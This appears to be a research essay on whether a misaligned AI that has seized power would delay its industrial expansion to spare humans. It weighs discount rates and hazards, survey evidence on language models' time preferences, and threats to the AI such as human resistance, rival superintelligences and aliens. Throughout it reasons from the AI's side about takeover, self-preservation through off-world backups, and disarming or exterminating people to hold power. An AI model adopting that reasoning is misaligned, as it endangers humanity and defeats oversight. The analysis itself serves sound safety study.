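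A danger that ends on a fixed date has a very different effect. Suppose the AI must survive a hundred dangerous years, after which the danger passes regardless of what the AI has built. Waiting a month doesn't make the dangerous period longer or worse, so the AI loses only reach. Dasgupta and Maskin make a related point about someone deciding whether to do an unpleasant job on 1 April or 15 April. Any risk before 1 April affects both options equally, so it shouldn't change the person's preference.

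A deadline can also make delay much more dangerous than a constant hazard does. If a rival will certainly attack in a year and the AI needs eleven months to build a defence, it can wait three weeks at no extra risk, but waiting two months would be fatal. When the AI doesn't know the date, the risk added by waiting is the probability that the attack falls between the day its defence would have been ready without the delay and the day it will be ready with it. A constant hazard is the special case in which this probability depends only on the length of that gap, provided the AI has survived until the gap begins.

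The formula should therefore include only the hazard that the delay adds. An AI in a very dangerous world may lose little by sparing people if it would face almost the same dangers anyway. It may also be able to deal with the worst dangers first. If it could protect itself within days and then slow down to keep people alive, only the remaining danger would count against waiting.

The size of the loss also matters. The formula assumes that ruin is total and permanent, so a 1% chance of losing half of everything should count as 0.5%. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* makes a similar correction in its account of humanity's far future. It allows for events that destroy a civilisation, such as a war or a lethal pathogen, and events that create one where none existed. Either sort of event wipes out the effect of earlier efforts to improve humanity's chances. For an AI, the counterpart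 to a new civilisation would be a surviving copy or a successor with the same goals that later took up its work. The more likely that is, the less the AI loses if it is destroyed.

Waiting might even reduce the danger. According to Ord, a patient AI that is otherwise safe should accept a year's delay if it raises the chance of reaching the launch date by just one part in five billion. For an AI with a 1% yearly hazard, a month's delay must reduce later risk by at least 0.083% of its total value to make up for the added hazard (calculated here). An AI that used the month to test its probes or check its successors' goals might achieve that, and would then lose nothing overall by waiting. But these benefits would offset the loss from sparing people only if the AI would otherwise have skipped the tests. A sensible AI that needed a month of testing would take it anyway, and might be able to protect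 people in that same month.

### The far future survives small risks better than a month does

Tarsney asks whether someone with $1 million should spend it on reducing the risk of human extinction or on public health in poor countries. He assumes that humanity eventually settles other stars, so the value of its future grows with the cube of time, and that each year carries a constant chance of an event that cancels the donor's effect. He writes that this chance "acts like a discount rate". According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, reducing extinction risk does more good in expectation as long as the yearly chance is below about 0.000135. Tarsney considers that figure towards the high end of plausible values.

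An AI with the same hazard rate would lose about eleven parts in a million by waiting a month (calculated here). That is more than ten times the largest loss that an AI with a motive of one millionth would accept. So a risk low enough for the far future to dominate a donor's decision can still be high enough for this AI to refuse to wait.

The two results are compatible because the donor and the AI face different decisions. The donor compares an enormous but uncertain future with a fixed amount of good today, so the size of the future can make up for a lot of risk. The AI compares its whole future with the same future a month later, so the size of that future is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

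### What if the AI doesn't know the rate?

An AI would rarely know its hazard rate exactly. It might think it is almost certainly safe, with a small chance that it has overlooked something serious. To estimate how much value it would lose by waiting, it has to average over these possibilities.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, worked out this averaging for public projects whose benefits arrive centuries later, such as measures against climate change. Nobody knows what interest rate will be appropriate then. He showed that the correct method is to average the discount factor, which is the fraction of its value that a payoff retains, and that averaging the rates themselves gives the wrong answer. Over time, compound interest shrinks the factor in high-rate scenarios almost to zero, so those scenarios barely affect the average.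 The effective rate therefore starts at the mean of the possible rates and falls towards the lowest.

Over a delay as short as a month, the effective rate for an uncertain AI is almost exactly the mean hazard, not the lowest it considers possible, because no plausible hazard has had time to reduce the AI's chance of survival very much. This assumes that an AI that survives the wait has an equally valuable future in every scenario, as it would if the danger ended when its expansion began.

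An AI might be 99% sure that it faces no danger and give a 1% chance to a hazard of 10% a year that lasts until its expansion begins. Its average hazard is then 0.1% a year, so a month's delay reduces its total value by 0.0083%. Over a century, the hazard would almost certainly destroy the AI if it existed, so waiting that long reduces the total value by just under 1%. The century is 1,200 times as long as the month, but the loss is only about 120 times as large (calculated here).

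The AI also learns about its hazard by surviving. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a model by Peter Sozou in which the hazard is constant but unknown, and the longer a payoff lasts, the lower the hazard probably is. After ten uneventful years, the AI in the example should reduce its credence in the dangerous scenario from 1% to about 0.37%, which brings its average hazard down to 0.037% a year (calculated here). Delay would be less risky by then, but that comes too late to help people. The industrial expansion would threaten them in its first years, so the AI has to slow down when it has had the least time to find out how safe it is.

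An AI with a very small motive would find it nearly impossible to be sure enough of its safety to wait. With a motive of one millionth, it would accept a month's delay only if it gave the same 10% hazard less than about one chance in 8,300. With a motive of one billionth, the limit is about one in eight million (calculated here). It is hard to see how any reasoner could be that sure about a world in which it had just seized power, though a real AI might not work with probabilities this small. Tarsney notes that expected-value arguments about the far future can depend on "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs", and he leaves open whether to accept such reasoning. An AI that rounded remote dangers down to zero would be easier to persuade to wait.

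Weitzman's result applies to the size of the discounted universe because the horizon is billions of years. Suppose the AI assigns a 99% probability to facing a 1% yearly risk of total ruin forever, and a 1% probability to being perfectly safe. The safe scenario alone contributes an expected 10¹⁹ stars, so the Sun's share is about one part in 10¹⁹, far below one in 100,000. The probability of being safe would have to fall to around one in 10¹⁶ before the nearby stars mattered as much as the distant galaxies (calculated here). This AI would also lose little from a month's delay, because nearly all its expected value comes from the safe scenario, where the delay only reduces how much it can reach, by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total.

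A danger that ends once the AI has spread can make delay matter a great deal to the AI while the Sun and Earth still matter little. A time preference in the AI's goals makes both matter more, because distant galaxies don't recover their full value even in scenarios where the AI is safe. An AI that discounts the future by 1% a year values the universe at about 100,000 stars, however safe it is.

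## Would a misaligned AI discount the future?

At a discount rate of 1% a year, an AI loses 0.083% of its total value by waiting a month, and a small motive to spare people could not outweigh that loss. Whether a misaligned AI would discount at all depends on its goals, which nobody can yet determine by inspecting a trained system. An AI could also prefer to act early for reasons that a constant yearly rate doesn't capture.

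### What would an AI have to want?

The table shows how much a month's delay would lose the AI for some plausible candidates. It assumes that the AI faces no danger and that industry doubles every year (calculated here).

| What the AI wants | Price of a month's delay |
|---|---|
| As many stars as possible, discounted exponentially at 5% a year | 0.42% |
| As many stars as possible, discounted hyperbolically | About 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
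| As much industry as possible by a fixed date during the boom | 5.6% |
| As many stars as possible within a century | 0.25% |
| As many stars as possible within a million years | 0.000025% |
| One task finished, worth a tenth less for each week it is late | 37% |
| A fixed amount of something, at any time | Nothing |
| Earth in particular, at any time | Almost nothing |

The second row may look wrong, because hyperbolic discounting is the usual description of human impatience. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus*, give the formula, in which a reward x after a delay d has the value

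x / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steep the discounting is. With k at 0.05 a year, a reward keeps half its value after 20 years and still has 2% of it after a thousand. Exponential discounting at 5% would leave less than one part in 10²¹.

For a hyperbolic discounter with an annual discount rate of k, a month's delay reduces the value of an immediate reward by a fraction of about k/12. It reduces the value of a galaxy a billion years away by about one part in 12 billion, almost regardless of k (calculated here). The number of stars within reach grows much faster than hyperbolic discounting reduces their value, so nearly everything this AI cares about is extremely far off, and it would wait a month almost as readily as an AI with no time preference. This only holds if it wants the galaxies. A hyperbolic discounter with goals it can satisfy on Earth would still face the full k/12 loss.

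While industry is growing exponentially, an AI that wants as much of it as possible on a certain date ends up with 5.6% less if it starts a month late, whether the date is two years away or ten. A month's delay matters much less once growth depends on how far the AI's spacecraft have travelled. If the AI only needs to finish something by the date, a delay does no harm unless it is longer than the time to spare, in which case the AI loses everything.

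An AI that wants one task done soon, such as solving a particular problem or recording a high score on a test, has no use for galaxies. Its loss from waiting depends entirely on how much it minds being late.

An AI's utility might be bounded. For example, it might want only enough hardware to run one program, which a single solar system could supply. If it doesn't mind when it gets the hardware, it loses nothing by waiting a month, even if some distant resources become unreachable. But nearly all of its value would come from early resources, so any time preference it did have would apply to things it expected soon.

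The last row covers Christiano's AI that wants Earth for a datacenter. If it is patient, it can easily accept the month's delay but not giving up the planet, so it might move people to shelters in space or upload them, and then dismantle Earth.

### The case for impatience

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A discount rate is part of a goal, so the thesis covers discount rates. An AI that discounted the future by 50% a year could still be a brilliant planner, but it would focus its planning on the next few years.

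That makes impatience possible without making it likely. A goal includes discounting only if somebody or something puts it there. "Make as many paperclips as possible" contains no date, and an AI that pursued it literally would have no time preference. Even if a randomly chosen discount rate would almost never be close to zero, that doesn't make impatience likely, because goals don't come with randomly chosen rates.

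Training could do it. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high ones. Many versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor, γ, which is a number between 0 and 1. The system's score for a run is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.90 to the score if it comes after ten steps and 0.37 if it comes after a hundred, so training favours systems that get there quickly. Developers can also reward speed directly, by deducting something for every extra step or by stopping the run after a time limit.

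The discount applies per step, and steps can be any length. If each step takes a tenth of a second, a reward loses half its value in about seven seconds, and an hour's delay reduces its value by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁷. An AI with that preference wouldn't care about any takeover that took an hour. If each step is a day's work, a month's delay reduces the reward's value by 26% (calculated here), which is still far too much for a small motive to outweigh.

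### Why a training discount need not become a preference

γ belongs to the procedure that decides which actions to strengthen. The system doesn't observe it, and nothing requires the trained system to contain a copy. What training leaves behind is a set of habits and perhaps goals that happened to score well.

AI systems with very different goals can score equally well in training. One system works fast because it wants reward soon. Another wants to acquire galaxies, and works fast because good scores make developers more likely to deploy it. A third has no preferences about the future and has learned to be quick. If every training episode lasts a few minutes, the systems' choices won't distinguish them, because no choice involves a trade-off between this year and the next century.

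Developers also choose γ for reasons that have little to do with patience. Rewards that come many steps after an action also depend on many events in between, so they are weak evidence of whether the action was good, and discounting them makes training less noisy. When a language model gets a single score at the end of its answer, developers often set γ to 1, which means no discounting.

A system can look short-sighted without having a time preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) makes this distinction in its model of how AI systems play economic games. One part of the model describes which outcomes a system values, and another describes how it decides. The second part includes a discount factor and a probability that the system looks only one step ahead. A system with a discount factor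 of 1 ranks its moves by the final result, while one with a factor of 0 considers only what the next move brings.

A model might grab quick rewards because it plans poorly or because it has a genuine time preference. Poor planning should disappear as systems improve, while a time preference could survive any increase in ability. A developer couldn't tell from the behavior alone which was the cause.

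Training could still plausibly make an AI impatient. An AI that learns to finish tasks quickly might come to want things finished quickly, especially if all its training consists of short tasks with time limits. But the discount factor γ in the training code is a poor guide to how strong that preference would be.

### The case for patience

Not aging is probably the most intuitive reason to expect an AI to be patient, but it is a weaker reason than it looks. Because an AI doesn't age, it could expect to have nearly all of its existence still ahead of it.

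People discount the future partly because they might die before it arrives. An immortal AI wouldn't have that reason, but it could still care less about the distant future, even though it would be there to see it. With a time preference of 5% a year, it would value an outcome 0.42% less if it came a month later.

People, too, can care about the future more or less than their life expectancy would suggest. Parents save for years they won't live to see, while many young smokers heavily discount the decades ahead of them. The length of an AI's life would matter more if it valued its own experience equally at all times, because a month would then be a tiny part of a very long total. But that assumes the AI is patient, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

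Human impatience evolved in animals that died young and often lost what they had saved. An AI has no such history, so there is less reason to expect it to be as impatient as people are. However, it learns from a vast amount of human writing and may pick up some impatience from that.

A second argument is that a reflective AI would come to share Ramsey's view of time preference, find its own arbitrary and drop it. This assumes that the AI cares whether its preferences are arbitrary. A misaligned AI might already have arbitrary goals, such as making paperclips, and if it is content with those, it is hard to see why it would object to an arbitrary preference for achieving them soon. It would also judge any change to its time preference by its current goals, and by those goals a more patient successor would waste effort on a future that barely matters.

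Economists also argue that patient agents end up richer, which is a third argument. Suppose two AIs start with equal wealth, earn the same return, and each year spend a share of their wealth equal to their discount rate. This is the best policy under a common assumption about how utility grows with spending. If one discounts at 1% and the other at 5%, the patient one is 55 times as rich after a century (calculated here), but only 1.5 times as rich after ten years and 0.3% richer after a month.

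Selection for patience through saving is therefore slow, while the danger to people from industrial growth comes in the first few years. It also requires rivals, so a single AI that held all the power could stay impatient without losing its position to one that saved more. Selection before the takeover might matter more, if systems with long horizons are better at gaining power.

Patience may also affect whether an AI spares people. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligence that does so if it is patient enough to want their future output. As for delay, the three arguments together make it reasonable to expect a misaligned AI to be more patient than a typical person, though that doesn't require much patience. An AI ten times as patient as someone who discounts at 5% a year would still lose 0.042% of its value by waiting a month, enough to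 outweigh a motive worth one ten-thousandth of that value.

### Planning to be patient later

Hyperbolic discounters, unlike exponential ones, can decide now to be patient later and then change their minds when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, if discounting depends only on how far away a reward is, only a constant discount rate always avoids it.

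Suppose an AI expects to take power in ten years and then carry out a project on Earth that is worth 100 to it. Waiting a month first so that people can get to safety would raise the value to 101, because it cares about them slightly. The AI discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.2 a year. Ten years ahead, it values starting at once at 33.3 and waiting at 33.5, so it intends to wait. When it takes power, it values starting at once at 100 and waiting at only 99.3, so it starts at once and people die. Its preference switches three years and four months before the takeover (calculated here).

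*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes a standard test for this pattern.

 

In this 2024 paper, a language model chooses between a small reward now and a larger one after a short wait, then makes the same choice with both rewards delayed far into the future. Choosing the small reward in the first case and the large one in the second indicates hyperbolic discounting. The paper also quotes the economist David Laibson, who wrote that such preferences imply "a motive for consumers to constrain their own future choices". People do this when they put money into a pension that penalises early withdrawal.

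An AI that foresees that its preferences will change, but can't bind itself, can still choose the best plan that its later self will follow. In this example, it might build the shelters and move people into them early, while it still wants to.

If an AI that discounts hyperbolically can rewrite its own goals, the best successor by its current preferences is one that keeps today's weight for each calendar date instead of recalculating the weights as time passes. The successor's yearly discount rate starts at k and falls over time. With k at 0.2, the rate is 20% on the day of the rewrite, 10% five years later and 1% after 95 years, so the AI eventually becomes very patient, but slowly.

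If the AI discounts the future as people do, its willingness to wait depends on when it rewrites its goals. If it does so ten years before taking power, a month's delay at the takeover loses about 0.55% of the value, and its 1% motive to wait is enough. If it first gets access to its goals on the day it takes power, it locks in the full 20% yearly discount rate for that month. The delay then loses 1.6%, and the AI refuses to wait (calculated here).

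Developers are unlikely to let an AI edit its own goals while they still control it, so the later date is the likelier one.

An AI that discounts the future exponentially never disagrees with its earlier plans, so it has no reason to change its discount rate and would protect it along with its other goals. Deliberate self-modification therefore tends to remove inconsistent time preferences but not steady impatience, though an AI's goals might also change in ways it didn't intend.

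### What do language models choose?

The only direct evidence on the time preferences of AI systems comes from asking language models to choose between money now and more money later. In 2024, Ross, Kim and Lo offered models sums of up to $1,000 after delays ranging from a month to 50 years. Every model they tested discounted more steeply than people do.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models discount future money exponentially or hyperbolically. The models chose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to the results. The hyperbolic curve closely matched the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the exponential fitted badly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved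 with scale, but this trend covers only models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because the researchers left out the rest.

They conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future. The hyperbolic shape of the discount curve can't support that on its own, because a hyperbola with a large discount rate k still removes most of a reward's value within a few years.

The most careful test of how steeply AI models discount the future comes from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), which asked 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025 to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. Each question was repeated 20 times, with the order of the options swapped in half of them. The best-fitting yearly discount rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If an AI discounted everything exponentially at those rates,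 it would lose between 0.32% and 0.95% of its total value from a month's delay (calculated here).

The rates for five of the models show how much the answers depend on the delay:

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
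| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

These rates don't look much like hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbola fitted to GPT-4o's one-month rate would give 12% at one year, roughly double the rate it showed, and 9.9% at five years. Hyperbolic discounting also implies that the rate keeps falling as the delay grows, yet 12 of the 16 models had a higher rate at five years than at one (both comparisons are calculated here from the published rates). Fish and colleagues suggest that the high one-month rates might reflect the bother of switching to a later payment.

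Other tests have found less consistent choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used rewards of about $25 to $85 and found that most models' choices didn't vary with the delay and reward size as any normal discounting would predict. These models included several that reason at length before answering.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports values of k between an eighth and a third of people's, meaning the models were more patient than people, the reverse of the 2024 finding. They were still far less patient than the models in *EconEvals*. The k values come from a 27-question test designed for humans. If k is a daily rate, as is usual for this test, a month's delay would reduce a reward's value by about 5% to 12% for the models and 28% for people (calculated here). Asking for step-by-step reasoning made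 a small model more impatient and a slightly larger one more patient.

The same researchers tested whether models could take a deadline into account. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the first option could meet. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the ten-year option about half the time, even though it missed the deadline, and its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first. Of 30 models, only some of the most advanced chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

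Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, recorded the internal activity of the larger Qwen3-32B on short-term and long-term answers and took the average difference between the two. Adding this difference while the model answered money questions made it more patient, and subtracting it made it less patient. Across delays from an hour to ten years, the unaltered model required on average 2.7 times as much money to wait. The strongest adjustment towards the long term lowered this multiple to 1.1, and the opposite adjustment raised it to 8.3.

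A random change of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects, so the direction does have something to do with time. It may also reflect abstractness and lack of urgency, since long-term answers tend to be more abstract and less urgent. The strongest pushes were also large compared with the model's normal activity.

### From money to galaxies

A perfectly patient person should still take $100 today over $103 in a year if a bank pays 5%. Most of the rates in *EconEvals* are close to ordinary interest rates, and the models were choosing on a user's behalf, so they may just have been giving sensible financial advice. When told which interest rate the user wanted, every model tested this way applied it correctly at least 94% of the time.

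The reasons models give for taking money sooner support the same conclusion. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month. It mentioned emergencies, the chance that the payer would default, and the mental effort of keeping track of the payment. None of these is a pure time preference, and none would apply to an AI that owned everything.

Stated preferences also don't reliably carry over into behaviour. Abels and colleagues used 15 established questionnaires and similar tests to measure how much language models cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The results didn't consistently predict what the same models did in three games where those concerns conflicted. Behaviour in one game predicted behaviour in another better than the test results did. They didn't test time preference this way, but there is no obvious reason it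 would be an exception.

The delays tested are also far too short to show which discount curve a model would follow over the long term. GPT-5's answers fit an exponential and a hyperbola about equally well over five years. Extended to a century from GPT-5's one-month rate, the exponential leaves 0.45% of a reward's value and the hyperbola leaves 16%. For an AI that wants as many stars as possible, a month's delay would remove a share of the value more than 100 million times larger under the exponential than under the hyperbola (calculated here).

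The tests are also too coarse. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes a test in which models choose between 13 to 20 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. A model that waits for 20 cents instead of taking 19 shows only that its discount rate is below 89% a year. The finest one-month question in *EconEvals*, $100 now or $100.10 later, corresponds to 1.2% a year, which is about the most that an AI with a motive of one thousandth could tolerate. A test for the patience that a motive of one millionth requires would need a later offer of $100.0001 (calculated here).

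The experiments are more informative about where time preferences come from. Fish and colleagues gave six models 36 versions of the question that differed only in the user's name, and the choice of model explained 98% of the variation in the results. Models from different developers, and successive models from the same developer, differ consistently on identical questions. Their discount rates evidently depend on how developers build and train them, and don't settle at zero as models become more capable. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, among the newest and most capable models in the study, was the least patient or very close to it at every delay up to a year.

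## What could destroy or stop the AI while it waits?

An argument that Bostrom first made about humanity shows how little danger it would take to make a patient AI hurry.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the stars. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains 10¹³ stars, that machines around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could therefore run 10³⁸ minds at a time, so each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. If each star instead supported ten billion biological people, a more cautious assumption, the loss would still be over ten trillion lives a second.

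Bostrom concludes that safety should come well before speed, even though delay loses so many lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. A month's delay loses about 10³⁵ lives on his first estimate, but this is only one part in 12 billion of what the supercluster could support over a billion years (calculated here), and extinction would lose all of it. He estimates that lowering the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

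Bostrom says the argument holds for any view that adds up value across the universe and discounts the future little or not at all, whether or not it values human lives. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible fits that description. By waiting a month, such an AI loses 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of its final reach. If waiting and hurrying differ in their risk of ruin by more than one chance in 67 billion (calculated here), that difference outweighs the loss from delay, and the AI should choose the safer option. People usually read Bostrom's rule as advice to slow down, but for the AI, hurrying could be safer.

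### Everything on one planet

Until the AI has working industry elsewhere, a single disaster on Earth could destroy it. Natural disasters are the easiest to quantify because *Homo sapiens* has survived them for about 300,000 years. If nature had more than one chance in 130,000 of wiping people out each year, the odds of surviving that long would be below 10% (calculated here). An AI with a motive of one millionth could accept a risk of one in 130,000 a year while it waited a month, since its limit is about one in 83,000 a year. With a motive of one billionth, the limit is one in 83 million a year, and 300,000 years of survival isn't enough to show that the natural risk is anywhere near that low.

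An asteroid last caused a mass extinction 66 million years ago. If such impacts happen once in 100 million years, the chance of one in a given month is about one in 1.2 billion, just under the limit for a motive of one billionth. The AI could also check for approaching asteroids. Astronomers have already found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none of those is on course to hit Earth this century.

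Human survival may be a poor guide to what machines can survive, though. The solar storm of 1859 disrupted telegraphs across Europe and North America and hurt hardly anyone, but an AI depends on power grids. If we assume a storm that size comes every 150 years, the chance of one in a given month is one in 1,800. An AI with a motive of one millionth could accept that risk only if fewer than about one such storm in 550 would be fatal to it (calculated here).

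There has never been a machine civilisation, so there is no record of how often they fail. Individual machines fail all the time, and the standard remedy is to keep copies. Suppose the AI runs in five data centres, each with a 1% chance of being lost in a given month. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same month is one in 10 billion. But they probably aren't independent, because the data centres may share software, a chip supplier or a power grid. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that hits every copy, the total risk is at least one in a million, however many copies there are. A shared fault is probably a greater danger to the AI than asteroids are, and much harder to estimate.

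### Would people fight back?

If the AI spares people, it leaves eight billion potential opponents alive, so it has to count the risk they pose for as long as they could threaten it, not just during the month's delay.

Levin expects people to fight back if the oceans are about to boil, and he sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions and tolerates the survivors. His argument also suggests that an AI could reduce resistance by keeping the planet livable. People might still fight because they were losing control of the world, but they would have less reason to risk everything.

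Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks an AI without total dominance might improve its odds of keeping power by exterminating most people, and that this is more likely the weaker the AI is. He adds that killing fewer people could help it keep human allies for a while. He guesses that if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself, including any killing to hold on to power, would kill about 25% of people on average and have a 5% chance of killing everyone.

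Christiano makes a similar distinction between weak and very powerful AIs in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. Killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but he considers the advantage negligible for a very powerful one. He argues that even a "moderately advanced civilization" could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humans.

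Whether this is true in the first months depends on what the trillionth is a fraction of. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 20 times humanity's present power use, enough for a great many guards. But an AI that has just taken over has only about as much power as humanity uses now, and a trillionth of that is about 20 watts, enough for a couple of light bulbs.

Christiano's claim seems more plausible if the trillionth refers to the AI's final reach. If industry doubles every year, the AI can devote 0.4% of its starting base to guarding people, and the resulting delay reduces its final reach by a trillionth. At today's scale, 0.4% is about 70 gigawatts, the output of 70 large nuclear reactors (calculated here). This assumes the short delay is itself safe.

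His one-in-a-billion figure is harder to assess, because he doesn't derive it. If the inconvenience meant ruin, a risk that size would completely cancel out a one-billionth motive, which may be why he says "much less". The figure seems plausible for an AI with far better technology that faces people without weapons, networks or spare industry, but it is a very confident claim about a kind of conflict that has never happened.

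### A second superintelligence

Soares is more worried about what people might build. Humans who have made one superintelligence can probably make another, and the second could rival the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to make all its infrastructure robust against whatever they built next. The alternative is surveillance that catches every attempt, even as clever people try to evade it.

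Carl Shulman, who has long written about advanced AI, replies in the same thread that guarding each person with several superintelligent "AI police" would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive. The police could also help run people's habitat and control its technical infrastructure. They wouldn't need special technology, since they would be copies of whatever the AI already uses to protect itself elsewhere.

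His comparison works for efficient hardware. A resting human body uses about 100 watts and its brain about 20, so five guards as efficient as brains would use as much power as the person they guarded. Guarding eight billion people this way would take 0.8 terawatts, about 4% of humanity's present power use. Today's chips are far less efficient. A server with eight top-end AI chips draws around 10 kilowatts, so one server per person would need 80 terawatts, about four times what humanity uses now (calculated here). An AI that had just taken over couldn't supply that much power.

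The AI could guard machines instead of people. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, and the most advanced chips come from a few factories that all depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nobody could build a new chip factory in secret during a month's delay. The AI would have to worry about what people already had, such as hidden stocks of chips and copies of existing models. Any rival AI already running would be a separate problem.

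The danger from human builders is therefore probably greatest in the first weeks and falls after that. If the AI's industry doubles every year while it controls everyone else's computing, its lead grows about a thousandfold in a decade. Soares's objection gives an AI more reason to disarm people quickly than to kill them, unless it has too few resources to watch the chips.

### Somebody else's galaxies

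Bostrom limited his estimate to one supercluster. He explained in a footnote that the larger the region, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled part of it before people arrive. If others are on their way, an AI that waits could lose galaxies to them.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate how soon this might happen. Their model covers "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, and stop only where they meet one another. It has three parameters:

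- **How the odds of advanced life grow with time.** If life has to pass n very unlikely "hard steps", the chance that it has passed them all by time t grows as tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues use the history of life on Earth to choose a middle estimate of six.
- **How often grabby civilisations appear.** They treat humanity's date as a typical one for such a civilisation to start, whether or not people ever become grabby.
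- **How fast they expand.** Slow expanders would cover large, visible patches of the sky, and astronomers see none. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers get to see them coming. The empty sky therefore suggests that grabby aliens, if they exist, move at a large fraction of light speed.

If advanced life requires six hard steps, most of it should appear long after today, around stars that outlive the Sun, so humanity looks oddly early. The model's explanation is that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, and a species like humanity can only arise in a region of space before they arrive.

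Hanson and colleagues conclude that such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. Humanity's descendants could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

An AI that delays expanding by τ years meets its neighbour closer to home, by half the distance it would have travelled in that time, because both frontiers are advancing. If they were due to meet after T years, the AI loses about 3τ / 2T of its territory. For Hanson and colleagues' range of T, the loss is between 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ of its territory for each year of delay, or 4 to 40 times λ. A month's delay then loses between one part in 16 billion and one part in 1.6 billion (a rough figure calculated here, ignoring the expansion of space). In the worst case, the loss is more than half the size of a one-billionth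 motive, but still smaller than it.

Aliens could be closer than the model implies. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without leaving conspicuous traces, which would make an empty sky weak evidence that no aliens are coming. Hanson and colleagues also consider aliens that are slower and harder to notice. But a month's delay would lose one part in a million only if the AI's frontier and the aliens' were due to meet in about 125,000 years (calculated here), so the aliens would practically have to be in the Milky Way already.

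A crowded universe would not necessarily make delay much worse either. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* applies the self-indication assumption, which says roughly that your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers like you exist. On that assumption, a civilisation leaving the galaxy will almost certainly encounter others, and 95% of the reachable universe will already be taken when Earth's descendants get there. If the other 5% were a sphere around Earth, its radius would be about 6 billion light years, and an AI would lose 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it for each year of delay (calculated here), which is hardly more than λ. The AI would get far less than it could in an empty universe, but would have little extra reason to hurry.

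Hanson's blog post *What Is At Stake?* puts the deadline at a billion years, after which Earth's descendants could still influence the mix of alien cultures they had joined. An AI that had to negotiate or fight at a border with aliens would care about its strength there as well as how much space it held. Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) assumes that borders would hold, because a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources before an invader took them, so an invader that wanted only resources would lose by attacking.

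### Backups before the boom

Asteroids, solar storms and human attacks are most dangerous to an AI that is all in one place, but the AI could spread out while still sparing people. Sparing people delays the heavy industry that would overheat the planet, and the AI doesn't need that industry to send a copy of itself to the Moon or an asteroid. It needs only rockets, which already launch hundreds of times a year without making Earth unlivable. The AI could send backups first, then start the industrial boom, and slow down to spare people only when the damage began.

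A backup copy on a disk couldn't carry on the project, because that requires mining, generating power and eventually making chips. Armstrong and Sandberg's replicators would do all of this, with masses between 30 grams and 500 tonnes. About eight Falcon Heavy launches could carry 500 tonnes to low Earth orbit, though reaching the Moon would take several times as many. But nobody knows how to build such a machine. Until the AI learns how, its outposts would depend on spare parts from Earth and fail some time after Earth did.

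How the AI spares people therefore affects how safe the delay is. In Greenblatt's shelter plan, the AI builds at full speed and pauses only while it moves people inside. By then it may have had months of rapid growth to develop a working backup. To preserve the whole environment, the AI would have to limit its growth much earlier, possibly before any backup could survive alone.

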